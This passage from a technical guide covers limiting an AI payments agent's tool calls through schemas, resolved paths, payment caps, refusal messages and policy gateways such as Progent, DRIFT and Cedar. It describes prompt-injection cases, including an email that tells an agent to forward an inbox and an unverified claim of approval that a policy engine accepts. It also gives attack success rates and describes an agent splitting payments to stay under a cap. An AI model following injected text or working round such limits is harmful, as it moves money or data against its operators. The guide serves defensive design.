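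If a developer sends the tight `pay_supplier` schema to Claude in strict mode, the request fails because the schema contains `minimum`, `maximum` and `maxLength`. The company needs a full version of the schema for the server and a reduced one for the model. A script should produce the reduced version from the full one, or the two will become inconsistent. The missing limits can go into the parameter descriptions, where the model can at least read them. Anthropic's software libraries can convert schemas with unsupported limits automatically, so a successful request doesn't prove that the cap applied during generation.

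An `enum` can sometimes replace a numeric range. Anthropic's booking example lists the passenger numbers from 1 to 10. This won't work for 500,000 possible amounts, and it's awkward for a list of suppliers, because the provider must recompile the schema whenever the list changes. Anthropic also stores compiled schemas for up to 24 hours, separately from messages and with weaker protection for health data, so it prohibits putting patients' information in schemas. Suppliers' names are less sensitive, but a company should still know that they would be stored there.

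The guarantee has exceptions. If Claude refuses a request or reaches its output length limit, the result may not match the schema. Values from an `enum` may also come back with different capitalization and no error, so Anthropic advises developers to ignore case when comparing them. A single request can include at most 20 strict tools. A company with more tools than that should reserve strict mode for those where a malformed call would do serious damage.

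A subtler problem is that constrained generation replaces an invalid value with a valid one instead of rejecting it. Suppose an invoice is for 7,120 euros, which is 712,000 cents, and a maximum of 500,000 applies while the model writes. After the digits 71200, the software has to exclude another zero, so the result could be a valid call to pay 712 euros. An ordinary check after generation would have rejected the 712,000 and sent the invoice to an employee. An `enum` can likewise lead the model to write a wrong value when none of the listed values fits. This is a good reason to have the server apply the payment cap and to leave it out of the model's version of the schema, even where the provider supports it.

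For the same reason, the model must be free not to make a call. Google's function calling has a mode, ANY, that enforces the schema but also forces a call at every turn, which is a bad idea for an agent that moves money. VALIDATED suits the payments agent better because it enforces the schema and still lets the model answer in words. Google does not guarantee schema enforcement for AUTO, the default when a developer supplies only function declarations, so developers using Gemini have to switch it on.

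Anthropic tells developers that strict mode removes the need to validate and retry tool calls. That's true of types, but only if the call comes from a model in strict mode. A tool can't determine whether it does, because another client, an older model or an employee's test script can send the same request. Google tells developers to always validate values in their application and to handle output that fits the schema but is wrong. AWS treats strict mode as one layer and puts a full schema check, including ranges and lengths, in the code that receives the call. This arrangement is right for `pay_supplier` because strict mode reduces failed calls and the check in the tool protects the money.

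### Resolving values before comparing them

A payment of 412,000 cents means the same amount in the check as it does at the bank. File paths and web addresses are less reliable, because the operating system or the network translates them before use, so text that passes a check may still lead to an unexpected location. The check has to translate the value the same way the tool will before comparing it.

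Suppose `read_invoice_file` takes a path and may open only files in `/srv/invoices`. It isn't enough to test whether the path starts with those characters. A path can include steps up to a parent folder, a link inside the folder can point to a file outside it, and the neighbouring folder `/srv/invoices-old` starts with the same text. In Python, a developer can resolve the path first and compare it folder by folder:

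```python
folder = Path("/srv/invoices").resolve()
target = (folder / requested).resolve()
if not target.is_relative_to(folder):
    raise ValueError("This tool opens only files in the invoice folder.")
```

`resolve()` follows symbolic links and removes `..` segments from the path. The tool then has to open `target`, not the path it received. Other users shouldn't be able to change links in the folder, since a change after the check but before the tool opens the file would invalidate the check.

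It's easier not to accept a path at all. `read_invoice_file` can take an invoice number and look up the file itself, so the model has no path to misdirect. The Model Context Protocol includes similar advice about handles, which are identifiers that a server issues and the agent passes back in later calls. On an authenticated server, having a handle doesn't prove permission to use it, so the server should check the caller's permission on every call. The protocol's guidance also recommends identifiers without internal structure, because structured ones are easier to guess. Invoice numbers usually run in sequence, which makes the next one easy to guess, so `read_invoice_file` needs the same permission check.

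None of the payments agent's tools takes a **web address**, but many agents have a tool that fetches pages. Such a tool should parse the address with a standard library, accept only encrypted connections, and check the entire host name against a list of allowed hosts. Checking only that the name ends in `example.com` would also accept `notexample.com`. A web server can redirect the tool to another address, so the tool has to check each new address before following it. The tool should also look up the host's numeric network address and refuse it if it is inside the company's own network. It should then connect to the numeric address it checked, because a second lookup may return a different one.

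The display name of an **email recipient** may be unrelated to the actual address, so the check has to extract the address and apply the same rule to cc and bcc recipients. Even an approved address can be a mailing list or forward its messages elsewhere, and the sender cannot tell. Taking the recipient from the supplier's record, as in the fixed payment notice that replaced `send_email`, avoids the problem of misleading display names but not that of mailing lists and forwarding.

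**Database queries** and **shell commands** are small programs, so there is no single value to compare with a limit. If a query always has the same form, the developer writes it in advance and passes the supplier number separately as a parameter. The database then treats the number as data, whatever it contains. If the agent writes its own queries, the database account's permissions have to limit what those queries can do. Shell commands are harder to bound. A shell expands abbreviations, joins commands and can start programs that start others, so checking the first word of a command against a permitted list gives little protection. The tool should start one fixed program directly, without a shell, and pass each argument as a separate item with its own bounds. An agent that needs an unrestricted shell should have it only inside a sandbox.

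### Limits that one call can't settle

Even a correctly resolved value can be wrong in context. The tight schema accepts a payment of 4,900 euros for an invoice that the company already paid last week. According to AWS, strict tool use doesn't cover relations between fields, conditions that depend on outside state, or values the model can't know.

JSON Schema can require one parameter when another is present, but it has no keyword for checking that a start date comes before an end date. AWS suggests an automated reasoning service for such constraints between fields. For two dates, one line of ordinary code is enough, and any reviewer can read it. Automated reasoning makes more sense when many conditions interact.

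For `pay_supplier`, the relation between supplier and invoice depends on **stored state**, because only the accounting database records which supplier issued which invoice. Before it pays, the tool should look up the invoice and confirm that:

- the supplier in the call is the one on the invoice;
- somebody with the authority to do so has approved it;
- nobody has paid it yet;
- the amount in the call equals the amount outstanding.

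The last check also rules out part payments. If the company sometimes pays in instalments, it should handle those outside the agent, or this check will have to accept any amount up to the total.

It's easy to write a limit without noticing that it needs stored state. Google Cloud's example of a good limit for a customer service agent allows at most $50 of credit per interaction, and none for a shipping delay if the order is less than five days old. The tool in the example takes an account, an amount and a reason, but no order date, so whatever enforces the limit must get the date elsewhere. "Per interaction" is also ambiguous. Two $40 credits in one conversation would be within the limit if an interaction is a single call, but not if it's the whole conversation. In Google's system a language model checks these limits, and Google advises using hard numbers because models handle them better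 than words such as "reasonable". A program can compare an amount with 50 exactly, so there's little reason to leave that comparison to a model.

**Totals over time** need a counter that persists between calls. The counter has to be tied to the bank account, because a counter for each session would restart at zero with every new session. The tool has to reserve the amount before it sends the transfer, or two simultaneous calls for 4,000 euros each could both go through when only 4,000 euros remain under the limit. If the transfer fails, the tool has to release the amount. If the total resets at midnight, the agent can transfer the full limit just before midnight and again just after. A total over the previous 24 hours prevents this, though employees may find it harder to predict when the agent can pay again.

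A **provenance condition** limits where an argument's value can come from, rather than what the value can be. One such condition for `pay_supplier` requires `search_invoices` to have returned the invoice number during the same run. If the model invented the number, or copied it from a supplier's message, the call fails even if the invoice exists.

Another of Google Cloud's examples shows why a value's origin matters. A rule forbids an agent from starting a marketing campaign without explicit approval from a manager. The user writes that a vice-president has approved a budget of $50,000, and the model passes the vice-president's email address as the approval. The policy engine allows the call because the conversation documents an approval, but the only evidence for it is the user's own statement. With a provenance condition, the engine would accept an approval only if it came from the company's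 approval system.

A gateway can enforce the condition on invoice numbers by storing every number in the search results and checking the number in each call against that list. This gets harder when the model transforms a value. The sum of three invoices, for example, appears in no search result, so the tool should do the addition itself. A provenance condition establishes only where a value came from, so a misled agent could still choose a genuine invoice that isn't due until next month. Only a check of the due date would prevent that.

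If the tool can fetch a value itself, there is no need to track where the value came from. `pay_supplier` already fetches the bank account from the supplier's record. That record is only as trustworthy as the process for changing it. If an email to the accounts department is enough to change a supplier's bank details, a fraudster can redirect payments without manipulating the agent.

### Working out a payment cap

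In an invented example, a company finds that 990 of its last 1,000 supplier payments were at most 4,800 euros. With a cap of 5,000 euros, at most ten of the 1,000 would have gone to an employee. The company shouldn't set the cap at its largest past payment, because a single unusual purchase, such as a 60,000-euro machine, would raise the limit for every call.

The cap limits one payment, but a misled agent can make several. Let *C* be the cap, *n* the number of calls the tool accepts in a day and *T* the daily total. If every other check fails, the most the company can lose in a day is

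*L* = min(*n* × *C*, *T*).

With eight calls a day and no daily total, *L* is 8 × 5,000 = 40,000 euros. A daily total of 20,000 euros halves *L*. The server must enforce the limit of eight calls. If eight is only the usual number of payments, a misled agent could make 80, and the 5,000-euro cap on each would still allow a total of 400,000 euros. The Model Context Protocol requires servers to limit how often a client can call a tool, but lets the developer choose the number.

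The company could also reach 20,000 by lowering the cap to 2,500 euros. If 900 of the 1,000 payments were at most 2,500 euros, the other 100 would exceed the new cap.

| Cap per payment | Daily total | Worst loss in a day | Past payments over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | None | 40,000 | At most 10 |
| 5,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | At most 10 |
| 2,500 | None | 20,000 | 100 |
| 2,500 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 |

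At eight payments a day, 1,000 payments take 125 working days. Over that time, an employee handles about one payment every two and a half weeks with the 5,000-euro cap, or four a week with the 2,500-euro cap. If each takes 15 minutes, the lower cap requires 25 hours of work instead of two and a half, for the same worst loss as with the daily total. The daily total is clearly the better first step. The lower cap is worth considering only if the company can't accept a loss of 5,000 euros on a single payment.

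A limit on the daily total also blocks some legitimate payments, and the list of single payments doesn't show how many. Five payments of 4,500 euros are each within the cap but add up to 22,500. The company should add up its past payments by day and count the days above 20,000, which probably cluster at the end of the month. If there are many, it could raise the limit on those days or spread the payments out.

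The formula covers only one day, so if nobody notices the fraud for a working week, the loss can reach 100,000 euros even with the daily limit. A weekly limit would reduce this loss, and so would having an employee compare each day's report with the bank statement. Prices and suppliers change, so the company should repeat the calculation perhaps twice a year.

### Common faults

Most mistakes in bounds are small, and a few test calls will reveal them.

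| Fault | How it shows | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unanchored pattern | A valid invoice number with other text around it passes | Start the pattern with `^` and end it with `$` |
| Wrong units | Either nearly every payment fails, or a payment far above the cap passes | Put the unit in the parameter's name; test one cent above the cap |
| Negative amounts | A call for −1 cent passes, or the daily total falls after a payment | Set a `minimum` |
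| Split payments | The log has several payments to one supplier just below the cap | Require the full outstanding amount; add a daily total for each supplier |
| Comparison before resolving | The log has a permitted path, but the tool opened a file elsewhere | Compare, use and log the resolved value |

Wrong units are the most dangerous of these, because people notice the mistake only when it makes the limit too low. Suppose a payment tool should have a cap of 5,000 euros. If the developer enters 5,000 for an amount in cents, the tool refuses everything above 50 euros and someone soon complains. If the developer enters 500,000 for an amount in euros, the cap is a hundred times too high, but every legitimate payment still works, so no one will find out unless they test it.

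A payment amount needs a minimum as well as a maximum. A call for −15,000 euros is below any maximum, and if the tool adds it to the daily total, the agent can make another 15,000 euros of real payments that day without exceeding the limit. The counter should also reject negative values, in case somebody later removes the `minimum`.

An agent can also split a payment for innocent reasons. If it can't pay an invoice of 7,000 euros, it may try to pay 3,500 twice to finish its task. The check on the outstanding amount stops both calls. It doesn't stop payments on two separate invoices for 3,500 from the same supplier, so checking the total for each supplier is also useful.

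### Wording a refusal

When a tool rejects a value, the agent uses the error message to decide what to do next. The Model Context Protocol separates protocol errors, such as an unknown tool name, from tool execution errors, which include dates in the wrong format and values out of range. Clients should pass tool execution errors to the model so that it can correct the call, but they may withhold protocol errors. If a server reports an amount over the limit as a protocol error, the model may not receive the information it needs to correct the call.

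The protocol's sample message is for a flight with a departure date in the past. It names the field, states the rule and includes today's date, which the model may not have known. A refusal message should also make clear whether the model may try again.

| Cause | Poor message | Better message |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong form | "Validation failed." | "`invoice_id` must be INV- followed by 4 to 6 digits, for example INV-2291. Correct it and call again." |
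| Above the cap | "Amount too high." | "Not paid. The limit for one payment is 500000 cents. Do not split or reduce the amount. List INV-2304 in the report for an employee to pay." |
| Already paid | A database error with a line number | "Not paid. The status of INV-2291 is already 'paid'. Do not call again for this invoice." |

"Amount too high" is a poor error message because the agent's obvious correction is to try a lower amount. A better message gives the agent a way to finish the task without the payment. The model may ignore this message, so the tool must also refuse the reduced amount.

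In the MCP format, the refusal for the large invoice would be:

```json
{
  "resultType": "complete",
  "content": [
    {
      "type": "text",
      "text": "Not paid. The limit for one payment is 500000 cents. Do not split or reduce the amount. List INV-2304 in the report for an employee to pay."
    }
  ],
  "isError": true
}
```

AWS warns against passing raw error messages to the agent, because they can reveal details of internal systems that help an attacker probe further. It recommends giving the category of the failure without those details. For `pay_supplier`, the agent needs to know which rule it broke and what to do next. It doesn't need the supplier's bank account, the name of a database table or the amount left in the daily total, which would show a misled agent exactly how much more it could send. The message also shouldn't repeat free text from the invoice, because that would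 expose the model to the supplier's words, which the company has kept away from it.

The tool should stop accepting calls for an invoice after a few refusals, perhaps three, and pass the invoice to an employee. AWS also recommends an alarm for unusually high rates of validation failures, which can result from an attack or a badly chosen limit. If employees approve nearly every payment that the cap refuses, the cause is probably a cap that is too low.

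## Writing rules that are checked on every call

A schema limits a tool in the same way for every caller and every task, but some limits depend on who is calling or what the task is. For example, an accounts clerk may pay suppliers through the agent but an intern may not, and this week's run should pay only this week's invoices. A gateway can apply such limits by checking each call against its policy. Progent, built by Shi and colleagues, is a good example to study because its rules have a precise grammar and a short decision procedure.

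### The parts of a rule

A Progent rule has this form:

*E* *t* when { conditions }, fallback *f*

*E* is the effect, either "allow" or "forbid", and *t* is the name of one tool. The conditions are tests on the call's arguments, and the rule applies only if all of them hold. A condition can compare numbers, look for a value in a list, match text against a regular expression, check the length of an array, or combine such tests with "and", "or" and "not". The fallback replaces a blocked call. It can stop the agent, ask the user to decide, or return a message to the agent.

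Four rules for the payments agent could look like this:

```
1  allow  search_invoices when { status = "approved", limit ≤ 50 }
2  forbid pay_supplier    when { supplier_id in ["S-0377"] },
                          fallback request user inspection
3  allow  pay_supplier    when { 0 < amount_cents, amount_cents ≤ 500000 }
4  allow  write_report    when { name match "^payments-[0-9]{4}-[0-9]{2}-[0-9]{2}$" }
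```

In this example the company is in a legal dispute with supplier S-0377, so an employee has to look at every payment to it. The allow rules have no fallback because Progent's procedure only runs the fallbacks of forbid rules. The rules can only check the arguments of a call, so the tool's own code checks whether an invoice is still unpaid.

### How a call passes or fails

For each call, the gateway goes through four steps:

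1. It selects the rules for the tool in the call.
2. It tests the forbid rules. If one applies, it blocks the call and runs that rule's fallback.
3. It tests the allow rules. If one applies, it passes the call on unchanged.
4. If no rule has applied, it blocks the call and runs a default fallback.

No model takes part in these steps, so the same call under the same rules always gets the same result. Here are three calls to `pay_supplier`:

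| Arguments | Forbid rules | Allow rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-0482, INV-2291, 412000 | Rule 2 doesn't apply | Rule 3 applies | The payment goes ahead |
| S-0377, INV-2310, 90000 | Rule 2 applies | Not tested | Blocked; an employee decides |
| S-0519, INV-2304, 712000 | Rule 2 doesn't apply | Rule 3 fails on the maximum | Blocked by default |

The second call would have satisfied rule 3, so the order of the steps matters. The third call gets the default fallback, which in Progent is a message with a reason and a request to try other tools or arguments. When a payment is above the cap, this message could prompt the agent to try a smaller one, so the company can add a rule that forbids amounts above 500,000 cents and includes an instruction to leave the invoice to an employee.

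### Changing the rules during a task

An agent with varied work can't use one fixed set of rules. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the agent only needs to search the mailbox, but once it reads the list, it needs three more tools to summarize recent emails and post the summary to Slack. One of those emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. The to-do list and the injection both arrive as text from a tool, and following either one requires more access.

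In Progent, a language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before the agent has read anything from outside. After each tool call, a model decides whether the policy may need an update, without seeing the tool's result, which could contain an injection. If an update may be needed, a model reads the result and proposes a new policy. Because this step involves untrusted text, a program then compares the proposal with the current policy.

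Let *A*(*P*) be the set of calls that policy *P* allows. A new policy *P*′ narrows *P* if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

which means that *P* already allowed every call that *P*′ allows. Any other update is an expansion, even if it adds a single call and removes thousands.

These sets are too large to compare call by call. Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that works out whether any values can satisfy a logical formula. For a tool *t* with argument values *v*, the decision procedure becomes the formula

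Φ*ₚ*(*v*) = (no forbid rule for *t* applies to *v*) and (at least one allow rule for *t* applies to *v*).

The update is a narrowing if, for every tool and all values *v*, Φ*ₚ*′(*v*) implies Φ*ₚ*(*v*). The solver can check this by looking for a counterexample, a call that the new policy allows and the old one blocks.

Suppose `search_invoices` has returned INV-2291 and INV-2296, and the model proposes restricting rule 3 to those two invoice numbers. No counterexample exists, because any call that satisfies rule 3 with the extra condition also satisfies it without the condition. The update is therefore a narrowing, and it also gives the company the provenance condition it wanted for invoice numbers.

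Suppose the model proposes to allow payments only to S-0482 but raise the cap to 600,000 cents. This removes most of the calls that the old policy allowed, but the update is still an expansion because the solver finds a payment that only the new policy allows, 550,000 cents to S-0482. Deleting rule 2 would also be an expansion, because payments to S-0377 would then go through without an employee.

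A narrowing can take effect automatically because it only removes permissions. If an attacker causes a bad one, the agent may fail to pay an invoice on time, but it can't make a payment that the earlier rules blocked. An expansion may be necessary for the task or may help an attacker, and the solver can't distinguish the two. Progent therefore sends expansions to an approver, which the company can set to refuse them all, accept them all, accept them for certain tools, or ask a person.

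### What the guarantee covers

Between two approvals, the set of allowed calls can shrink but never grow:

*A*(*P*₀) ⊇ *A*(*P*₁) ⊇ *A*(*P*₂) ⊇ …

Shi and colleagues call this monotonic confinement. It holds even if an injection completely controls the model that proposes the updates.

The guarantee is only as good as the first policy, because the solver has no earlier policy to compare it with. An employee who writes "settle the invoices due this week" hasn't mentioned a maximum. If the model then writes a rule that allows payments of any size, every later policy can allow them too.

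The rules also don't prevent harm done through permitted calls, such as paying INV-2296 three weeks early. Shi and colleagues give the example of an attacker who gets an agent to prefer one product among several valid choices. They place such attacks outside Progent's scope, along with attacks that change only what the agent writes to the user.

The guarantee fails if an employee approves requests carelessly. If they approve an injected request for `send_email`, the agent can send email, and the next comparison uses this wider policy as its baseline.

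Finally, the rules apply only to calls that reach the check. Progent can run as a proxy, which requires no change to the agent, but tools built into the agent application may then bypass it. A company that builds its own agent can instead include Progent as a library, which takes a few lines of code and covers the built-in tools too.

### What the experiments measured

AgentDojo, the first of the two test suites, simulates banking, Slack, travel and office tasks and plants attackers' instructions in the tools' results. Shi and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024 both to run the agent and to write the rules. A fixed policy allowed harmless read-only tools in every task, and the approver accepted every expansion. In this set-up, 1.0% of attacks succeeded. On ASB, which has ten scenarios, they used no fixed policy, and 3.9% of attacks succeeded, compared with 70.3% without Progent.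 On both suites, the agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as it did without Progent.

These figures measure how well GPT-4o writes rules and how rarely injected text led it to write bad ones. They don't test monotonic confinement, because the approver accepted everything, so the solver's verdict made no difference to what the agent could do. Shi and colleagues chose this setting to represent a user who approves every request, and they also tested other settings on AgentDojo.

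| Setting | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No rules | 39.9% |
| First policy only, with no updates | 2.5% |
| Updates on, every expansion accepted | 1.0% |
| Updates on, every expansion refused | Slightly below 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

Most of the improvement comes from the first policy, which a model writes before it sees any untrusted text. The 0% in the last row depends on a reviewer with strong security awareness, who never gives the agent unrestricted use of a payment tool and rejects any malicious recipient. Few employees will be that careful when they are tired or rushed.

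Only 6% of the updates were expansions, so approval needn't take much time. But the fixed policy already allowed the read-only tools, and without that policy the agent would probably have needed approval more often.

The failures on ASB mostly involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Manually written rules reduced the rate there to 0%. On AgentDojo, Shi and colleagues left out two travel-task attacks that steer the agent to a different but legitimate hotel. That is consistent with Progent's stated scope, but the 1.0% therefore excludes a kind of attack that such rules can't stop.

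Attackers who know about the updates could target them. Shi and colleagues tried three such attacks, including text that asked the model to allow all tools, and the success rate rose only slightly. The rules have less room to help with newer models, since only 6.8% of attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4 without rules, compared with 0.5% with them.

Progent did less well when a different group tested it. *DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) ran it with the smaller GPT-4o-mini and found attack success rates of 9.4% on AgentDojo, down from 30.7% without a defence, and 15.8% on ASB. The paper compares Progent with its own system and cites an earlier version of Progent, which may explain part of the gap. The weaker model is probably another reason. A company that lets a model write its rules should test them with the model it will use.

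### Who writes the rules

A person can write every rule by hand, as in the ASB test that reached 0%. This suits the payments agent, which has few tools and does the same job every week. But a policy broad enough for an assistant that gets a different request every hour would also let many attacks through.

A **model can write the rules from the user's request**, as in Progent. DRIFT, by Li and colleagues, uses a more detailed plan. Before the agent reads any outside data, a model writes the shortest sequence of tool calls that would complete the task and a checklist of values for each call's parameters. During the task, the software compares each call with this plan.

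When a call departs from the plan, DRIFT's response depends on the type of tool. A model has sorted the tools into those that read, those that write, and those that affect a third party, such as `send_email`. DRIFT allows unplanned reads. For the other two types, a model judges whether the call fits the user's intention, and if it doesn't, the software asks the user. DRIFT also has a model look for instructions in tool results that conflict with the user's request, and a program masks those instructions before the results enter the agent's memory.

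Li and colleagues added these parts one at a time on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, which makes it possible to see what each contributes.

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 30.7% |
| Fixed plan | 43.2% | 2.1% |
| Plan, with a model judging departures | 58.5% | 5.4% |
| The same, with injected instructions masked | 57.3% | 1.4% |

The fixed plan is safe, but the agent completes a third fewer tasks with it. The success rate drops sharply for tasks of three or more calls, because later calls often depend on the results of earlier ones. Relying on the model's judgement recovers most of the lost tasks, but about two and a half times as many attacks succeed. In these tests, asking the user counted as a refusal.

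DRIFT treats reads too leniently for the payments agent. An unplanned search could put every supplier's bank details in the model's context, and they could then end up in a report.

On AgentDyn, a newer benchmark of open-ended tasks that Li helped to build, every defence in the comparison did badly, and most blocked much of the legitimate work. CaMeL, which fixes its plan in advance under human-written rules, completed no tasks. DRIFT had the best balance, but none of these systems is ready to supervise a general-purpose assistant without a person.

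Third, a **model can translate a written policy** into formal rules, which a person then reviews. The model works before launch and does not judge calls. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* gives the example of a sentence that lets a user named refund-agent process refunds under $500. The service converts it into a rule in Cedar, a policy language that AWS developed. The guide warns against vague words and conditions of the form "A or B and C", which can be read in two ways.

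This suits companies that already have a payments policy in a document. Someone still needs to check the translation carefully, because a model can confuse units as easily as a developer can and turn a limit of 5,000 euros into `amount_cents <= 5000`.

### Rules about the origin of data

Rule 3 checks the amount of a payment but not whether that amount came from the accounting system or a supplier's letter. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) presents a system built around the origin of data. Its central rule is that untrusted data can't enter a privileged call without the user's approval.

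The system divides the agent into a trusted agent and an untrusted one. The trusted agent has all the tools but doesn't read untrusted text. When a tool returns such text, the software stores it and gives the trusted agent only a label, such as #DATA0. If the trusted agent needs a date or an amount from the text, it sends a question to the untrusted agent, which has few or no permissions and reads the text. The trusted agent receives the answer as another label.

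The trusted agent can use a label as an argument in a call. If the untrusted agent doesn't have permission to make that call, the software shows the user the value, its source and the proposed use, and asks for approval. The software also asks for approval before the trusted agent treats the text as instructions, for example to install a program by following a guide from the web. These alerts depend on labels and permissions, so no model has to judge whether the text looks dangerous.

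With GPT-4o, attacks succeeded in 81.4% of AgentDojo tasks without a defence and in none with this system. Kim and colleagues counted an attack as unsuccessful whenever the system raised an alert, so that result depends on users refusing every harmful request. Shi and colleagues instead assumed that users approve everything. Real employees will refuse some harmful requests and approve others, and how well they judge them depends partly on how many requests they receive. This system raised 1.49 alerts per task, compared with 4.11 for an agent that asks before every call.

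With the protection, the agent completed 61.9% of tasks instead of 81.4%, mostly because the models handled the labels badly, and it used 91% more tokens. Later models may make fewer such mistakes, but Kim and colleagues tested only models from 2024.

For the payments agent, the company could mark invoice numbers and amounts from the accounting database as trusted. Payments based on them would then cause no alert, but a payment that used a number from an invoice file still would. The company shouldn't mark the whole search result as trusted if it includes a description written by the supplier. Users can also choose to trust a source permanently, but an employee who does this to stop the alerts also removes the protection for that source.

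### Cedar rules at Amazon's gateway

AWS sells a gateway that checks tool calls against rules in Cedar. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), customers have been able to use the policy service in production since March. The rules are outside the agent's code, so a security team can change them without touching the agent. In Cedar, rule 3 becomes:

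```
permit(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Payments___pay_supplier",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<gateway ARN>"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("role") &&
  principal.getTag("role") == "accounts-payable" &&
  context.input.amount_cents > 0 &&
  context.input.amount_cents <= 500000
};
```

The role in this rule comes from the caller's login token, which the model can't alter, while the amount comes from the model. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that a single rule can therefore combine a fact about the caller with a limit on the model's output. The Progent version lacked this combination.

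Much as in Progent, a call goes through if at least one permit rule applies and no forbid rule does. A policy engine with no rules blocks every call. Like Uppala's gateway, this one hides tools that the rules would always deny.

Cedar has no loops and stores nothing between calls, which makes its rules easy to analyse mathematically. When someone writes rules in ordinary language, the service first checks that the tools and parameters in the translation exist. It then looks for rules that allow everything, deny everything or contain impossible conditions, such as a customer who is both gold and platinum. It also checks the rules against each other. In one of AWS's examples, one rule permits refunds under $100 for gold customers, but another forbids refunds under $500 for the same customers, so the first rule never has an effect. The service rejects the set until the author corrects it.

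This analysis can also compare an old policy with a new one, as Progent's solver does, but when a person edits the rules. In an example from AWS, a rule allows bulk discounts on orders of 50 or more, unless the order includes limited editions. An editor then adds a condition to the exception, so that it applies only to limited editions in quantities above 200. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, which the old rule blocked, even though the extra condition seems to make the rule stricter. The analysis labels the change "more permissive", and a company could require a second person to approve every change with that label.

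None of these checks can show that a rule expresses what its author meant. The 50-euro cap from the faulty translation is consistent, allows some calls and blocks others, so it would pass all the checks.

Cedar can only allow or deny a call, so it has no direct equivalent of Progent's option to ask the user. For tools that write to databases, send email or move money, AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* recommends a separate workflow that pauses the agent until someone approves. If nobody responds within a set time, the request should go to another person so that one employee's absence doesn't delay it.

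Plain Cedar can't express a rule such as "pay only after a search", because it has no record of earlier calls. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (August 2026) reported on a new language that can. AWS's *Policy authoring guide* now uses Dogwood for all new rules, and existing Cedar rules remain valid. AWS's *Temporal policies* says that a Dogwood rule can depend only on what happened earlier in the same session, so a daily total across several sessions still has to be tracked in the tool's code. These rules are also less simple, because the same call may fail at the start of a session and succeed later.

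Dogwood rules can also use scores from AWS's guardrails, which estimate, for example, how likely a text is to contain a prompt attack. AWS announced this connection in June in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026). The comparison of the score with a threshold is still exact, but the payment cap shouldn't depend on such a score, because it is an estimate and attackers can try to keep it low.

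### Organisation-wide rules and task rules

Some limits should hold whatever the task. Progent puts these in generic policies, which stay fixed while the task policy changes. The gateway checks each call against the generic policy first. If a generic rule allows or forbids the call, that decision is final. Otherwise, the gateway checks the task policy. If the company, the developer and the user each have a generic policy, the gateway checks them in order of priority.

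A task policy therefore can't allow a call that a generic rule forbids. Shi and colleagues also claim that the two policies together allow only calls that the generic policy allows by itself. This doesn't follow from their procedure, because a call that no generic rule covers passes to the task policy, which may allow it. In their own AgentDojo test, the generic policy allowed only read-only tools, and the task rules added the others.

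The procedure has another consequence that is easy to miss. A generic allow rule is final too, so a task policy can't narrow it. If the company made rule 3 generic, the agent could pay any invoice up to 5,000 euros, even after an update had restricted the task policy to INV-2291 and INV-2296. Rule 3 belongs in the task policy. The generic policy should contain the cap as a forbid rule:

```
forbid pay_supplier when { 500000 < amount_cents },
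       fallback return "Not paid. List this invoice for an employee."
```

Cedar rules have no order of priority. Any forbid rule on the engine can block a call, so a forbid rule for one task can narrow a company-wide permission. But any new permit rule may widen the policy unless a forbid rule covers the same calls. In both systems, limits that must always hold should be forbid rules. AWS also suggests forbid rules for emergencies, since a single unconditional one on `pay_supplier` immediately stops all payments.

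### Google's constraints in plain language

In what Google Cloud calls semantic governance, an administrator writes a constraint in English, such as a ban on automated refunds above $75. A language model applies that sentence directly to each proposed call, with no translation into a policy language. The call must also pass a second check, on by default, that it matches what the user wanted.

| | AWS | Google Cloud |
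|---|---|---|
| Form of the rule | Cedar or Dogwood code | English sentences |
| What judges the call | A rule engine | A language model |
| Information it uses | Caller's identity, tool, arguments, time; in Dogwood also session history and guardrail scores | User's request, constraints, list of tools, chat history, proposed calls |
| Where it blocks a call | Between the agent and its tools | Between the model and the agent, by removing the call from the model's response |
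| Contradictory rules | Automatic analysis finds them | The author has to avoid them |

The model can catch calls that no rule on arguments would. If a user asks for a calendar summary and the agent tries to send an email, the call may be plainly wrong even if it is within the agent's permissions. Google's check on the user's intention is for cases like this. A refusal includes a reason in plain language that the agent can pass on to the user.

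The model in Google's service is a less dependable judge than a rule engine. AWS's service turns an ambiguous sentence into a fixed rule that somebody can read and correct, whereas Google's model interprets the sentence again for every call and may not reach the same result each time. The model also uses the chat history, which led it to accept a user's claim that a vice-president had approved a budget. If that history includes tool results, injected text can reach the model that checks calls as well as the agent.

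The wording of a tool's definition can affect the verdict too. Google Cloud cuts off a tool's description after 750 characters and a parameter's after 300, so a warning at the end of a long description never reaches the judge. Constraints should use the same terms as the definition. Google lists "Don't give money back to angry shoppers" as a bad example, because the parameter is called `refund_amount` and "angry" is undefined.

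The constraints alone don't provide default deny. A call that no constraint covers passes as long as it fits the user's request. If an administrator turns off the intention check, every call passes unless a constraint prohibits it. Google accordingly presents the service as an addition to access control and network security, which have to provide the default deny.

For the payments agent, a rule engine should therefore enforce the cap, the caller's role and the ban on unlisted tools. A model could then check the remaining calls against a sentence such as "Pay only invoices that the employee asked to settle". It could refuse a payment but not approve one that the rules block. The model would sometimes refuse a legitimate payment, which an employee would then have to make by hand.

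## Testing the rules before they are switched on

A rule can fail by letting a harmful call through or by stopping legitimate work. Testing for only one fault tends to produce the other, since the easiest way to stop every harmful call is to stop nearly every call.

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), an October preprint, measured both. It describes software that turns a written policy into rules for tool calls. All three authors work for Corners, which owns the software and hasn't released it, so outsiders can check the published rules and results but can't repeat the whole process.

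### Faults that show in the rules themselves

NOMOS works in four passes:

1. **Parse.** A program splits the policy document into clauses.
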